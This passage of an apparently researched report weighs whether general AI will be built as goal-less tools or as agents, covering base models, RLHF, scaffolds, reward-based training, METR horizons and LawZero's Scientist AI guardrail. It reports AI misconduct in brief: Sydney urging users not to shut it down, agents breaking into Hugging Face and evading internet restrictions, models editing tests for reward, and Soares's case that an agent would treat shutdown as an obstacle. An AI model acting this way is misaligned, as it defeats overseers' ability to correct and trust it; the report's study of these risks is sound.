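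More basically, many of these choices are actions only in a limited sense. A program that picks the next vaccine test can print the answer and stop once it finds the threshold. AlphaGo had to act inside a simulated game during training, but a Go player can still use it as a tool by asking for a move and deciding whether to play it. People can therefore get much of the benefit Gwern describes while keeping control of what happens outside the computer.

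This may become harder to arrange as the searches inside tools grow more powerful. Gwern quotes Bostrom's worry that a program planning its own search could find a plan to acquire more computers and eliminate anyone likely to interrupt it. To carry out the plan, the program would need a way of acting on the world, such as internet access. A buyer who wants the program to gather its own data may well give it one.

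### Whose goal, and for how long

In 2019, Shah accepted that people build AI to help them achieve goals, but he argued that efficiency only requires the person and the AI *together* to be goal-directed, as an accountant and a calculator are. If the AI is much more intelligent than the person, the best arrangement is probably to let it make most or all of the decisions, and it may then look goal-directed itself. But even a small human role could make a difference. For example, a person might decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI might plan only for that day. Shah thought such an AI could be extremely useful without having any long-term goal, but he did not think it was safe, because very powerful optimisation over a single day could do a lot of damage.

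An AI that pursues an instruction until the evening is still goal-directed as this report uses the term. In Shah's example, the goal comes from the user and lasts no more than a day. The example is therefore a good reply to the claim that efficiency requires AI systems with lasting goals of their own, but a weaker reply to the claim that useful general intelligences will have goals at all. YouTube's REINFORCE system already has a horizon shorter than a day, at 4 to 10 hours.

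Google Maps is a harder case. Gwern suggests it may have become a "secret agent". Google presumably tests changes on its users and keeps those that increase traffic and advertising revenue. Drivers who follow the directions also alter the traffic that Google Maps then measures. But on this account, Google's staff help complete this feedback loop by deciding what to test and keep. The company and its product may pursue revenue together without the route-finding program pursuing anything, which is the possibility Shah had in mind.

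Shah also doubted that ordinary reinforcement learning would produce long-term agents. The systems he knew mostly repeated behaviour that had worked in training, and they trained on episodes of limited length. To train a program as a chief executive this way, developers would have to let it run companies many times and wait for the results. He accepted that better methods might avoid the problem, and language models have since given developers a different starting point. Even so, he expected goal-directed systems by default, partly because people can easily phrase what they want as goals.

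The investor Peter McCluskey asks how strong the temptation is to give AI systems broad goals, covering many subjects and long periods. He was trying to reconcile this temptation with Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI as separate services. He thinks the need for speed in trading provides little reason for broad goals. A firm can do all the learning and make the strategic decisions in advance, with people taking part, then deploy a program that only reacts to patterns in numbers and improve it later through a separate process. This answers much of the economic argument, because Amdahl's law gives the firm a reason to remove people from each trade but not from designing the strategy.

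McCluskey is less confident about work that is harder to specify. He imagines starting a pizza company. With a few hundred employees, he can still insist that every cook follow his recipe, although checking on them takes up most of his attention. With thousands, he has to delegate, so he asks employees to balance broader aims such as taste and health. To expand further, he stops managing and invests in many companies, rewarding them mainly for expected profits. As he expands, supervising the details takes more effort, so handing over a broader goal becomes more attractive.

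He thinks narrow services under human direction will be temporary, because human-computer chess teams worked well for about a decade before the person became mostly a liability. Assuming the leading developers are fairly responsible, he expects a gap of anywhere from months to a decade between human-level services and general systems with broad goals. He presents these as intuitions, and the range is too wide to give much guidance about timing. The pizza company example suggests that the pressure to use agents will come in jobs where writing detailed instructions costs a company more than the occasional bad decision.

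### When human approval is worth the delay

Removing a safety check can lose a firm money even if it pays off on most days. Suppose a trading firm earns an extra $10,000 a day without the check, but loses $3 million to an error once every 250 trading days. The errors cost it $12,000 a day on average, so it would do better to keep the check. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

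Liability changes this calculation by making a firm pay for the harm it causes others. But a bankrupt firm cannot pay in full, so a firm that could be bankrupted has too little reason to guard against the largest losses. In the story about the confused signs, the trader's manager worked out that another 20 seconds would have bankrupted the firm, and another 50 or so would have bankrupted its clearing broker, which was responsible for the firm's debts. Regulators can deal with this by requiring every competitor to keep the same check, so that no firm falls behind by doing so.

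Reviewers' contributions are also easy to underestimate. Gwern points out that human error causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and he doubts whether pilots still make flying safer. But accident statistics leave out the crashes that pilots prevented. Settling the question would require comparing flights with pilots to similar flights without them, just as the chess review requires the engine's results without its human partner.

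Correspondence chess is a current example of people approving every action. According to The Spectator, players may use computers freely and spend days or even weeks on a move. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* records a seven-player tournament that ran from August 2022 to June 2026. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, told American Chess Magazine (2023) that he looks for fixed pawn structures that allow long manoeuvring, even when the engine rates the position exactly equal. Such skill seems to have little room left. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards recalls winning a 1996 event with nine more wins than losses. In the world championship final he won, only the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to the forum discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*.

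Here a slow reviewer costs nobody any money, and people take part because they want to choose the moves. People still approve the moves, which is consistent with Gwern's argument, but we can infer little from this about what a business would do.

Online recommendation is at the other extreme. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes software that runs recommendation, search and advertising models for applications with an average of 400 million daily users. On one workload, each copy of the software handles more than 1,000 requests a second and answers 99% of them in under 35 milliseconds. If a person took one second to approve each answer, every copy would need about 1,000 people working at once, and users would wait roughly 30 times as long. A poor recommendation usually does little harm, so approving each one would make no commercial sense. People can still decide what the models should optimise, and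 can test changes before releasing them widely. A model that runs without individual approval may or may not have a goal, because a company can run a next-click predictor at this speed as easily as a system that plans for the whole session.

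## Language models: a general predictor turned into an agent

A base model is a language model that developers have trained only to predict text, yet it can translate a letter or continue a proof. By contrast, the model that now helps select YouTube's videos predicts clicks and is useful for little else. Base models are the strongest test so far of the funding argument, because developers paid a great deal for broadly capable systems without giving them a goal.

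*GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) compares GPTs, the models behind ChatGPT, to forklifts, which add strength to whoever drives them. At the time, the vast majority of the computing power that went into GPTs was used for predicting text. Developers have since turned these predictors into agents by training them to follow instructions, giving them software that lets them act, and rewarding them for completing long tasks.

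### Predicting the next token

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives the start of a document and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token that actually appears at position *t*. Suppose a document continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, this token adds 0.69 to the loss. A probability of 0.01 would have added 4.6. To write new text, ordinary software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the document and runs the model again.

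Each training update follows the gradient ∇ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). This is the REINFORCE update with a constant reward of 1, except that the document's author chose the token instead of the model. The model's predictions don't change the rest of the document, so a base model cannot reduce its loss by influencing the text it has to predict. YouTube's recommender, by contrast, could earn reward by changing what somebody watched later in the evening.

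Prediction produces broad abilities because the text covers so many subjects. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on Anthropic's research blog, gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. A model will continue it more accurately if it has learned long multiplication. Similarly, continuing many different chess games requires knowing the rules of chess. The essay adds that developers ultimately want the abilities a model acquires by learning to predict, rather than a predictor.

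This counts against the idea that a general intelligence needs goals to serve anybody's purpose. The developers had a purpose, and a system trained only to predict served it. Early base models were arguably too unreliable to count as general intelligences, but they were much broader than a calculator or AlphaFold. The evidence is still consistent with the weaker idea that goals make a general intelligence more useful, because developers mostly paid for the predictor in order to build something else from it.

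A base model may still have goals even though its training rewarded only prediction. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but people doing maths are not thinking about reproducing, and a monk can use the same brain to choose celibacy. He also describes research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents quantities such as the current line's character count as positions along helices in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the helices. This method would be hard to guess from the training objective.

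Alexander was arguing against people who dismiss language models as mere text predictors, but his comparison with evolution also implies that training for one thing can produce a system that pursues another. Being trained to predict text is therefore not enough to show that base models lack goals. A better reason to think they lack them is that acting on the world could not have helped the model during training. A commenter on LessWrong made this point about AI oracles in general, arguing that if a system cannot alter its training data to suit its future goals, it is unclear why training would favour mechanisms for having any.

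Behaviour provides some evidence too. In *janus simulators*, Alexander imagines somebody who has to predict the text of a manuscript as accurately as possible. That person might call the librarian at Oxford and ask what it contains. GPT would just predict the text, although it could probably explain how to make the call. The comparison is a little unfair because a base model has no telephone, but it illustrates how a system with the goal of predicting accurately might also seek out information.

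### Goals that belong to characters

Alexander was discussing the ideas of janus, a pseudonymous writer who describes a base model as a simulator. A simulator can produce characters with goals without having those goals itself, much as the laws of physics apply equally to a thief and the police officer chasing him.

Marks and colleagues gave a base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job. David has secretly wanted the same job for months. In the model's continuation, he gives her a lukewarm reference, which hurts her chances. To write this, the model has to represent what David wants and what he could do about it.

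David is goal-directed within the story. We can test whether the model has adopted his goal by changing the opening. If it said that David wanted to help Linda, the model would presumably write a warm reference rather than look for another way to get David the job.

The pseudonymous writer porby calls systems like this "goal agnostic" and sets out the idea in *FAQ*, a series of questions and answers. A goal-agnostic system meets two conditions:

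- It has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. One can describe it as preferring certain outputs for certain inputs, but not as preferring any state of the world whatever the input.
- A random sample of its behaviour is extremely unlikely to come from a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction.

To explain why both are necessary, porby imagines two programs connected to one switch. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The combined system has no unconditional preferences, since its behavior depends on the switch, but few people would want it. In a language model, the prompt acts as the switch. It might have 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which produces DevilBot, so a random prompt would almost certainly produce something harmless.

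However, users look for prompts that get difficult things done, and these are more likely to produce characters that plan and persist. porby accepts that a goal-agnostic system can be dangerous, and claims only that somebody has to make it dangerous. By contrast, a powerful optimiser with a badly specified goal causes trouble as soon as it starts.

Imitating a player who wants to win differs from searching for a way to win, even when both produce the same moves. A sufficiently strong predictor given the record of a game between excellent chess players can continue it with excellent moves. One can say that the player it imitates prefers some positions to others. But the model learned to play as part of a much wider range of human behaviour, so there is no reason to expect this player to sacrifice everything else for a win. A machine that searched all possible actions for the one least likely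 to lead to defeat might interfere with its opponent instead.

### What it takes to predict an agent

Yudkowsky objects to calling these models simulators or imitators. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he argues that predicting what somebody will write can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that reads 8,633 has to find the factors to predict what comes next, which becomes extremely hard for large numbers.

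Predicting human mistakes is also harder than making them. A person makes an error without trying, but a model has to know the person well enough to predict which one they will make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can guess all your errors and reproduce them on stage, but who need not be as prone to error as you are. He concludes that human ability does not limit what text prediction can teach a model, and that it would be surprising if a model trained on this different and harder task ended up thinking like a person.

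One commenter thought Yudkowsky had shown that the models are trained to predict, which nobody disputed, but not that they aren't simulators. Another replied to his comparison of difficulty that almost any task, including calculating digits of pi, leaves room to do better than people. A reviewer in 2024 added that the question no longer mattered in practice, since developers had stopped training models only on human text.

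Yudkowsky's argument implies that a very good predictor of planners must be able to plan. For example, to predict the text of a document about how an engineer dealt with a failed bridge design, a model may have to work out the engineer's next move. A model can have this ability without having the engineer's goal, just as a detective can reason through a burglar's plan without wanting to steal anything.

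But a model that can do this needs very little more to be useful to someone with a goal. Gwern had worried that searches inside tools might find dangerous plans. In a later note, which a commenter quotes in West (2023), *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, he writes that this possibility seemed mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

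### Training a model to follow instructions

A base model that receives a question may answer it, or may continue with more questions, as if the document were an exam. Developers at first avoided this by placing text before the question that made an answer more likely. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt from 2021 that contained fourteen conversations in which an AI assistant was helpful. When a user's request follows these, the most probable continuation is another helpful reply. The model is still predicting text, but the developers have chosen which character's words it predicts.

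Training can make this choice more permanent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes a complete answer to a request, and a score reflects how much people would approve of it. This score is the reward in an update of the same form as the one for YouTube's recommender. Helpful answers become more likely, and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. So the developers supply a general aim, roughly to be a good assistant, and the user supplies the particular task. Because the reward covers only one answer, this training does little to make the model pursue anything beyond that answer.

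Marks and colleagues think this stage mainly refines one of the characters the base model could already produce, which they call the Assistant. Their evidence includes experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. The models then expressed a desire to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. In their view, training on unrequested insecure code made the Assistant more like a malicious person, because somebody who secretly inserts a security flaw is probably malicious, while somebody who inserts one on request is just following instructions.

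A developer can therefore change what a character appears to want without intending to. The text that a model learned from can also suggest a goal. When Marks and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a remark about not revealing its "secret goal", the model continued that this goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded such a goal. However, the opening words had already implied a secret goal, so the result shows where the model got the idea of paperclips but doesn't show that it already had a goal.

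It is unclear whether the Assistant is the only thing in such a system that could have goals. Some people picture the model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons. Others picture it as an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the work, expresses the same doubt. Alexander considers the view that a pure simulator is nothing to worry about, but that one that successfully simulates an agent could be dangerous because the agent's goals might be bad.

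### Giving the model a loop

An assistant that answers one request at a time is still largely a tool. A scaffold is ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act repeatedly. AutoGPT, which appeared in 2023, is a well-known example. The core of such a program is short:

```
goal = user_request
history = []
while not finished:
    action = model(goal, history)
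    result = run(action)
    history.append((action, result))
```

Suppose a user wants to book a room for 40 people on Friday. The model first outputs a search for venues, and the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to `history`. On the next pass, the model receives the goal again along with the results, and outputs a message to the cheapest venue. If the venue replies that it is full, that reply is added to `history` too, and the model suggests another venue. The loop continues until somebody confirms a booking or the program reaches a limit.

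This is almost exactly the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011, which repeatedly queried a planner and carried out its answers. Tallinn's example had a malicious goal, but people wrote scaffolds to get ordinary work done. The separate parts become an agent because programmers connect them on purpose and the user supplies the goal, so this is not an example of spontaneous combination.

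Whether one calls the result a tool or an agent depends on where one draws the boundary. The model alone receives text and returns text, but the model and scaffold together are goal-directed, because they keep trying to book a room despite setbacks. The accountant and the calculator were a similar pair, except that the accountant understood the goal and kept pursuing it, whereas here a few lines of code keep the process going and the model does the thinking.

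Early versions were not very good at acting as agents. One participant in the 2023 discussion of the tool and agent predictions said that testers had to coax GPT-4 into doing things that should have required only rudimentary agency.

### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) doubts that anyone can keep a model's competence separate from its goals for long. In late 2023 he published *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in reply to people who thought language models had discredited everyone who had predicted agents.

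Soares uses "wanting" to mean something close to what "goal-directed" means here. If an AI produces the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, he says that it wants that outcome "in the behaviorist sense", whatever is happening inside it. We would not ordinarily say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

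He argues that difficult long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project, always involve surprises. A system that took up a new aim after each setback would never finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep noticing obstacles, finding ways around them and returning to the same target, which is what he means by wanting. He regards this as almost a tautology. In 2023 language models were poor at long tasks and seemed to want little, and he considered these more or less the same fact. If he is right, anyone paying for an AI that can do long tasks is also paying for one with goals, which is roughly the premise the funding argument lacked.

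Soares adds, with less argument, that the system's target may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of friends, and later invented contraception. A system that is very good at overcoming obstacles might likewise have a target nobody intended, and it would then treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle to overcome.

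The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that a model can help to complete a long task without wanting the result. A user can ask a model which action would do most to achieve X, carry out the action, report what happened and ask again. The answers will take account of obstacles, but the model will be equally helpful with Y if the user then asks about that. Christiano argued that the user can control what such a system pursues through the prompt, whereas arguments about dangerous AI depend on people lacking this control. He thought Soares had moved from a sense of "wanting" that nobody disputes to one that matters for safety.

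Another commenter described how developers could train for this separation. For a six-month project, they could have a person score how promising each hour of the AI's work looks, rather than reward the AI for the final result. The model learns to take actions that the reviewer will approve of, and does not need a goal for how things stand in six months. This might make it less effective, and the commenter admitted that the size of the loss is unknown. But feedback on six-month results would be slow and expensive to collect.

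The same commenter compared the arrangement to a company whose employees think only about the next task while a manager redirects them towards a distant aim. Someone objected that employees want things, such as pleasing their bosses. The commenter agreed, but thought it unclear whether these wants need to last very long.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, agreed with Soares, with a qualification. He thought that instruction-trained models in scaffolds like AutoGPT already wanted things to some degree. Such a system is much safer if users can read and change what it wants, but this does not show that it wants nothing. By the definition of goal-directed used here, Kokotajlo is right about the combined system, and Christiano is right that this does not show that the model itself has the goal. In the scaffolds of 2023, people wrote the loop and the prompt, and could usually read the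 model's intermediate plans in plain English.

The commenters also disagreed about chess. Soares had said that a chess program's ability to win however its opponent plays is a kind of wanting. One commenter pointed out that if he flipped the board over, the program would do nothing to stop him. It makes excellent long-term plans within the game but does not represent the room around it. A program can therefore pursue a goal past every obstacle in a narrow domain and do nothing to pursue it outside that domain. This reply is less reassuring about language models, because their training text covers rooms, boards and opponents.

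Another participant predicted with 85% confidence that AI could manage long tasks, such as writing a book with foreshadowing, while remaining as tool-like as GPT-4. Critics answered that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like", and one thought measuring it would take several scientific advances. The participant suggested settling a bet by polling researchers.

### Rewarding the end result

Several people who thought that the scaffold supplied the goal made an exception for reinforcement learning on long tasks. Suppose a model takes 200 steps to repair a program, and a test then gives a reward *R* of 1 if the program works and 0 if it does not. In its simplest form, the update is

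*R* × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over all 200 steps

where aₜ is the action the model took in situation sₜ. All the steps in a successful attempt become more likely, including those in which the model noticed a mistake and recovered. Over many attempts, the habits that distinguish success from failure gain the most. The training therefore directly rewards the persistence that Soares described, and the model may carry it into tasks where nobody's scaffold asks for it.

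The developers supply the goal at this stage by choosing the test, and the user later names the task. But training rewards anything that passes the test. If the model can edit the test, it may get as much reward for doing that as for repairing the program. Christiano expected a system that gets high reward in many different settings to end up with a goal of getting either reward or something that regularly accompanied it. He thought this depended on the system's general competence rather than on the length of the tasks.

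The commenter who described hourly reviews accepted that his reassurance would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came from this kind of training. Another commenter thought developers would be unable to resist the gains, because once anyone could make an agent more powerful by training it on results, some people would do so and others would see them profit.

porby expects self-interest to restrain them. Very strong optimisation for a stated goal often produces something the user did not want, and this is a commercial failure as well as a danger. A commenter gave the example of a program that learned to pause *Tetris* forever so that it would never lose. An AI whose only aim was never to lose at chess could simply refuse to play. Nobody would pay for either. porby puts the probability at about 70% that people can get far better than human performance from roughly goal-agnostic systems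 and that the industry will tend to prefer them.

The *Tetris* example gives developers a reason to improve their tests and to stop training before the results get strange. It is a weaker reason to avoid reinforcement learning, since a company can fix the faults it notices and still sell the model, though Soares was worried about the faults it doesn't notice.

### Longer tasks and more buyers

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about eight doublings from GPT-4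 in three years.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because its current tasks are too short to test systems at that level properly. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The GPT-5 figure predates the correction, but neither this nor the 16-hour limit changes the broad trend.

Soares predicted that wanting would grow along with these horizons. The horizons have grown greatly, but they measure what a model and its scaffold can finish together, so they don't show which of the two holds the goal or whether an agent would keep pursuing a task after its user changed the request. In the behaviourist sense, an agent that finishes half of all two-day jobs clearly wants something while it is working.

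Demand for agents has grown. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Reuters reported the same month, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, a figure that combines sales of assistants and agents.

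Developers have also found reasons to pause. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, the company announced a wider pause for its most capable models, covering training, evaluation and use with tools. Without tools, an agent becomes something like the planner that Karnofsky had expected any reasonable person to choose from the start.

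Investors have shown little sign so far of being put off by the pauses. Reuters reported on 29 September, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI may not get the money, and a few weeks is too short a time to judge. But if investors had concluded that agents were a mistake, the valuation under discussion would probably have fallen.

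### Who predicted better

In April 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4's release, Ben West asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone could yet judge the old predictions. Karnofsky had said that people should picture general AI as a tool by default, Yudkowsky had disagreed, and Gwern had predicted that agents would be more intelligent and more valuable than tools.

JP Addison thought both camps had been fairly wrong. AI had become more general than the tool camp expected, but it was "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had expected such general ability to require agency. Another participant, Habryka, disagreed with that description, arguing that the models were predicting people, who are agents, and that Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft had released earlier that year, had tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down.

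RobertM thought the distinction mattered little for safety, since a system that can produce plans for steering the world is dangerous whether or not it can carry them out. He added that even if a laboratory did not connect its model to anything, people on the internet had shown that they would quickly do it themselves. Connecting a planner to something that acts was thus both easy and tempting, whereas Karnofsky had claimed it would be neither.

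Kokotajlo made the most specific prediction. In April 2023, he said he would count himself very wrong if, by April 2028, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people or to learn as they went, even though nobody had coordinated to prevent more agentic systems. Given METR's measurements, his prediction has already mostly held up, although the pauses of 2026 show that developers can slow down when they are alarmed enough.

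West's question, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, also appeared on LessWrong. One respondent there credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like generative AI so early, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could, a judgment that has held up well.

Another answer defended a different part of Karnofsky's view. Soares had used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its only instruction is to fill a cauldron, to show how hard it is to give a machine a sensible goal. The commenter thought that a robot running a language model would fill the cauldron and stop, because such models understand what people mean by a request. Karnofsky's pseudocode had assumed a program that understood the mayor about as well as a person would, and Yudkowsky had called this component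 magical. Language models now provide much of that understanding, which they learned by predicting text.

Karnofsky was closer to the truth about how developers would first obtain general ability. Gwern had expected acting and choosing to be central to making a system intelligent, but a predictor learned a great deal before developers added the loop that let it act. Gwern was closer to the truth about what developers would do with that ability, because people had little interest in keeping prediction and agency separate, even though Karnofsky was right that they could be.

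## Scientist AI: a funded attempt to build general intelligence without goals

Most developers have turned their predictors into agents, but one nonprofit has raised money to try to build a highly intelligent system without goals of its own. In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched LawZero to build this system, which he calls Scientist AI. Waters (2025) reports in *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* that LawZero has nearly $30 million in initial funding and a staff of 15 researchers. One donor was Tallinn, who had told Karnofsky in 2011 how easily somebody could turn a planning tool into an agent.

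### What the funders want

Bengio expected the first $30 million to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports a later grant from the Gates Foundation, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million more. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year.

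In LawZero's (2026) announcement, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, presents Scientist AI as an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents" and says it does not pursue goals of its own. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants his country to have AI that it controls. LawZero expects the system to check what other companies' agents do, speed up scientific research and help people understand the risks of AI.

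These funders are paying for a system without goals because it would serve their purpose better than one with goals. This shows that such a system can attract funding. It is weaker evidence that anyone will succeed in building a general intelligence without goals, since LawZero has not built one yet.

It is also weak evidence of what ordinary buyers want, because the money comes from donors and governments. LawZero's staff told Patriquin that they had not decided what they would eventually sell, and that they first aimed to build a guardrail for existing models. Much of the demand for Scientist AI therefore depends on other companies continuing to build agents. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's executive director, said the staff would celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's.

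LawZero says it chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Government pressure may now be harder to avoid, because governments have promised it about seven times what the original donors gave.

### The three parts of agency

Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues set out the original design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The design has two main components. One is a model of the world that produces theories to explain observations, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

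In a later overview, LawZero describes agency as depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, each of which comes in degrees. An affordance is a means of acting on the world that a system has been given, such as a web browser or a bank account. LawZero wants as much intelligence as possible while limiting the other two. Karnofsky's planner mainly lacked affordances, because it displayed a plan instead of carrying it out. LawZero also tries to keep goals from forming during training.

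The overview calls the two components a generator and an estimator. Suppose a doctor asks why a patient has a rash. The generator might suggest a new drug, an infection or a change of soap, and the estimator gives each explanation a probability. The generator's suggestions can be creative because the estimator separately assesses whether they are true.

The same arrangement can check an agent's actions. If an agent proposes to delete some files, Scientist AI estimates the probability that this will cause harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. So even this modest use requires a very capable system.

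### Separating facts from claims

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the most detailed account of how such a system might avoid goals. They concentrate on one component, the Predictor, which takes some context *x* and a statement *y* and returns a probability Q(*y* | *x*). Training should bring this as close as possible to

Pₙ(*y* | *x*) = P₀(*y* | *x*, Dₙ)

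where Dₙ is a fixed set of *n* observations and P₀ contains the probabilities assigned before seeing them. Pₙ is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from the starting assumptions and the evidence. The paper calls a Predictor honest if it reports these probabilities without regard to what its answer will bring about. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor.

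Most human writing consists of claims, many of them false or self-serving. LawZero therefore plans to label its training data before training the Predictor on it. Software would record measurements and proofs as facts, and almost everything else as statements somebody made. For example, it would record "the Earth is flat" as a statement the Flat Earth Society made in 2025.

Suppose a company's press release says that its new pill lowers blood pressure. Before reading it, the Predictor gives the pill a 20% chance of working. If the company would make this claim with probability 0.9 if the pill worked and 0.6 if it didn't, the chance that it works is now

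0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

A base model continuing the press release would probably keep praising the pill, but the Predictor treats the praise as weak evidence. Similarly, it should treat a character's wish to avoid being switched off as a fact about that character, which it has to explain but has no reason to imitate.

The Predictor must be trained to judge whether claims are true, so that it learns about the pill and not just about press releases. A component called the Explainer suggests possible explanations for each record. If the record is somebody's claim, one of those explanations must be that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect true claims to do well as explanations because one fact can account for many separate records, such as trial results, doctors' notes and complaints from a rival company.

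This seems plausible for pills, but less so for subjects where nearly all the evidence is people repeating each other. A popular mistake can also explain many records at once. The paper treats this step as an assumption and suggests testing it, for instance by checking whether the Predictor answers paraphrases consistently and gives different answers to "X is true" and "somebody said X".

### Training that ignores consequences

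The second safeguard, which the paper calls consequence invariance, restricts training. Developers may train the Predictor to forecast the consequences of its answers, but they may not reward it, or choose one version over another, based on those consequences. This rules out rewards like the one YouTube's recommender received for what people watched later in the evening.

The formal definition uses reshufflings of the future. A reshuffling σ exchanges possible futures while leaving the past and all the prior probabilities as they were. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

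Q(σ*y* | σ*x*) = Q(*y* | *x*)

To see what this excludes, imagine a counter on a number line that moves one step left or right at a time, with odds that depend on the published forecast. If the forecast gives a 60% chance of moving right, the chance becomes 60%, and the same is true of any forecast between 25% and 75%. A Predictor could therefore steer the counter while remaining perfectly accurate.

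Left and right are otherwise equivalent here, so σ can swap them. Let *b*(*z*) be the forecast chance of moving right from position *z*, minus one half. Consequence invariance then requires

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*)

A Predictor that steered the counter towards 5 would have to favour moving right from both 3 and −3, but under the equation, a Predictor that favours right at 3 must favour left at −3.

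However, a Predictor that favours left at 3 and right at −3 satisfies the equation, and it steers the counter towards 0 from either side. This is goal-directed by the test of changing the circumstances. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the exception. Consequence invariance therefore excludes many goals but not all, and how many depends on how many symmetries the world has.

The paper proves that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. A partly trained Predictor usually won't be, because its errors are lopsided, so the paper requires only that the training process treat reshuffled Predictors alike. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

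### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The analysis of this risk considers a harmful event H and a guardrail that screens the Predictor's answers. For each answer, the guardrail calculates how much giving it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of H, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the Predictor's own estimate of the probability of H. If giving the answer would raise that probability from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

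A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than some chosen limit. For that to happen, the Predictor generally has to underestimate harm, since otherwise the guardrail would stop it. The main theorem says that

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups all possible Predictors into bands by their distance from the posterior. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the most that training can multiply this fraction within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

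The proof is short. After training, no band can have a dangerous fraction above C × R, so the average over all the bands can't exceed C × R. It is difficult to tell whether C and R are small, and the authors say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

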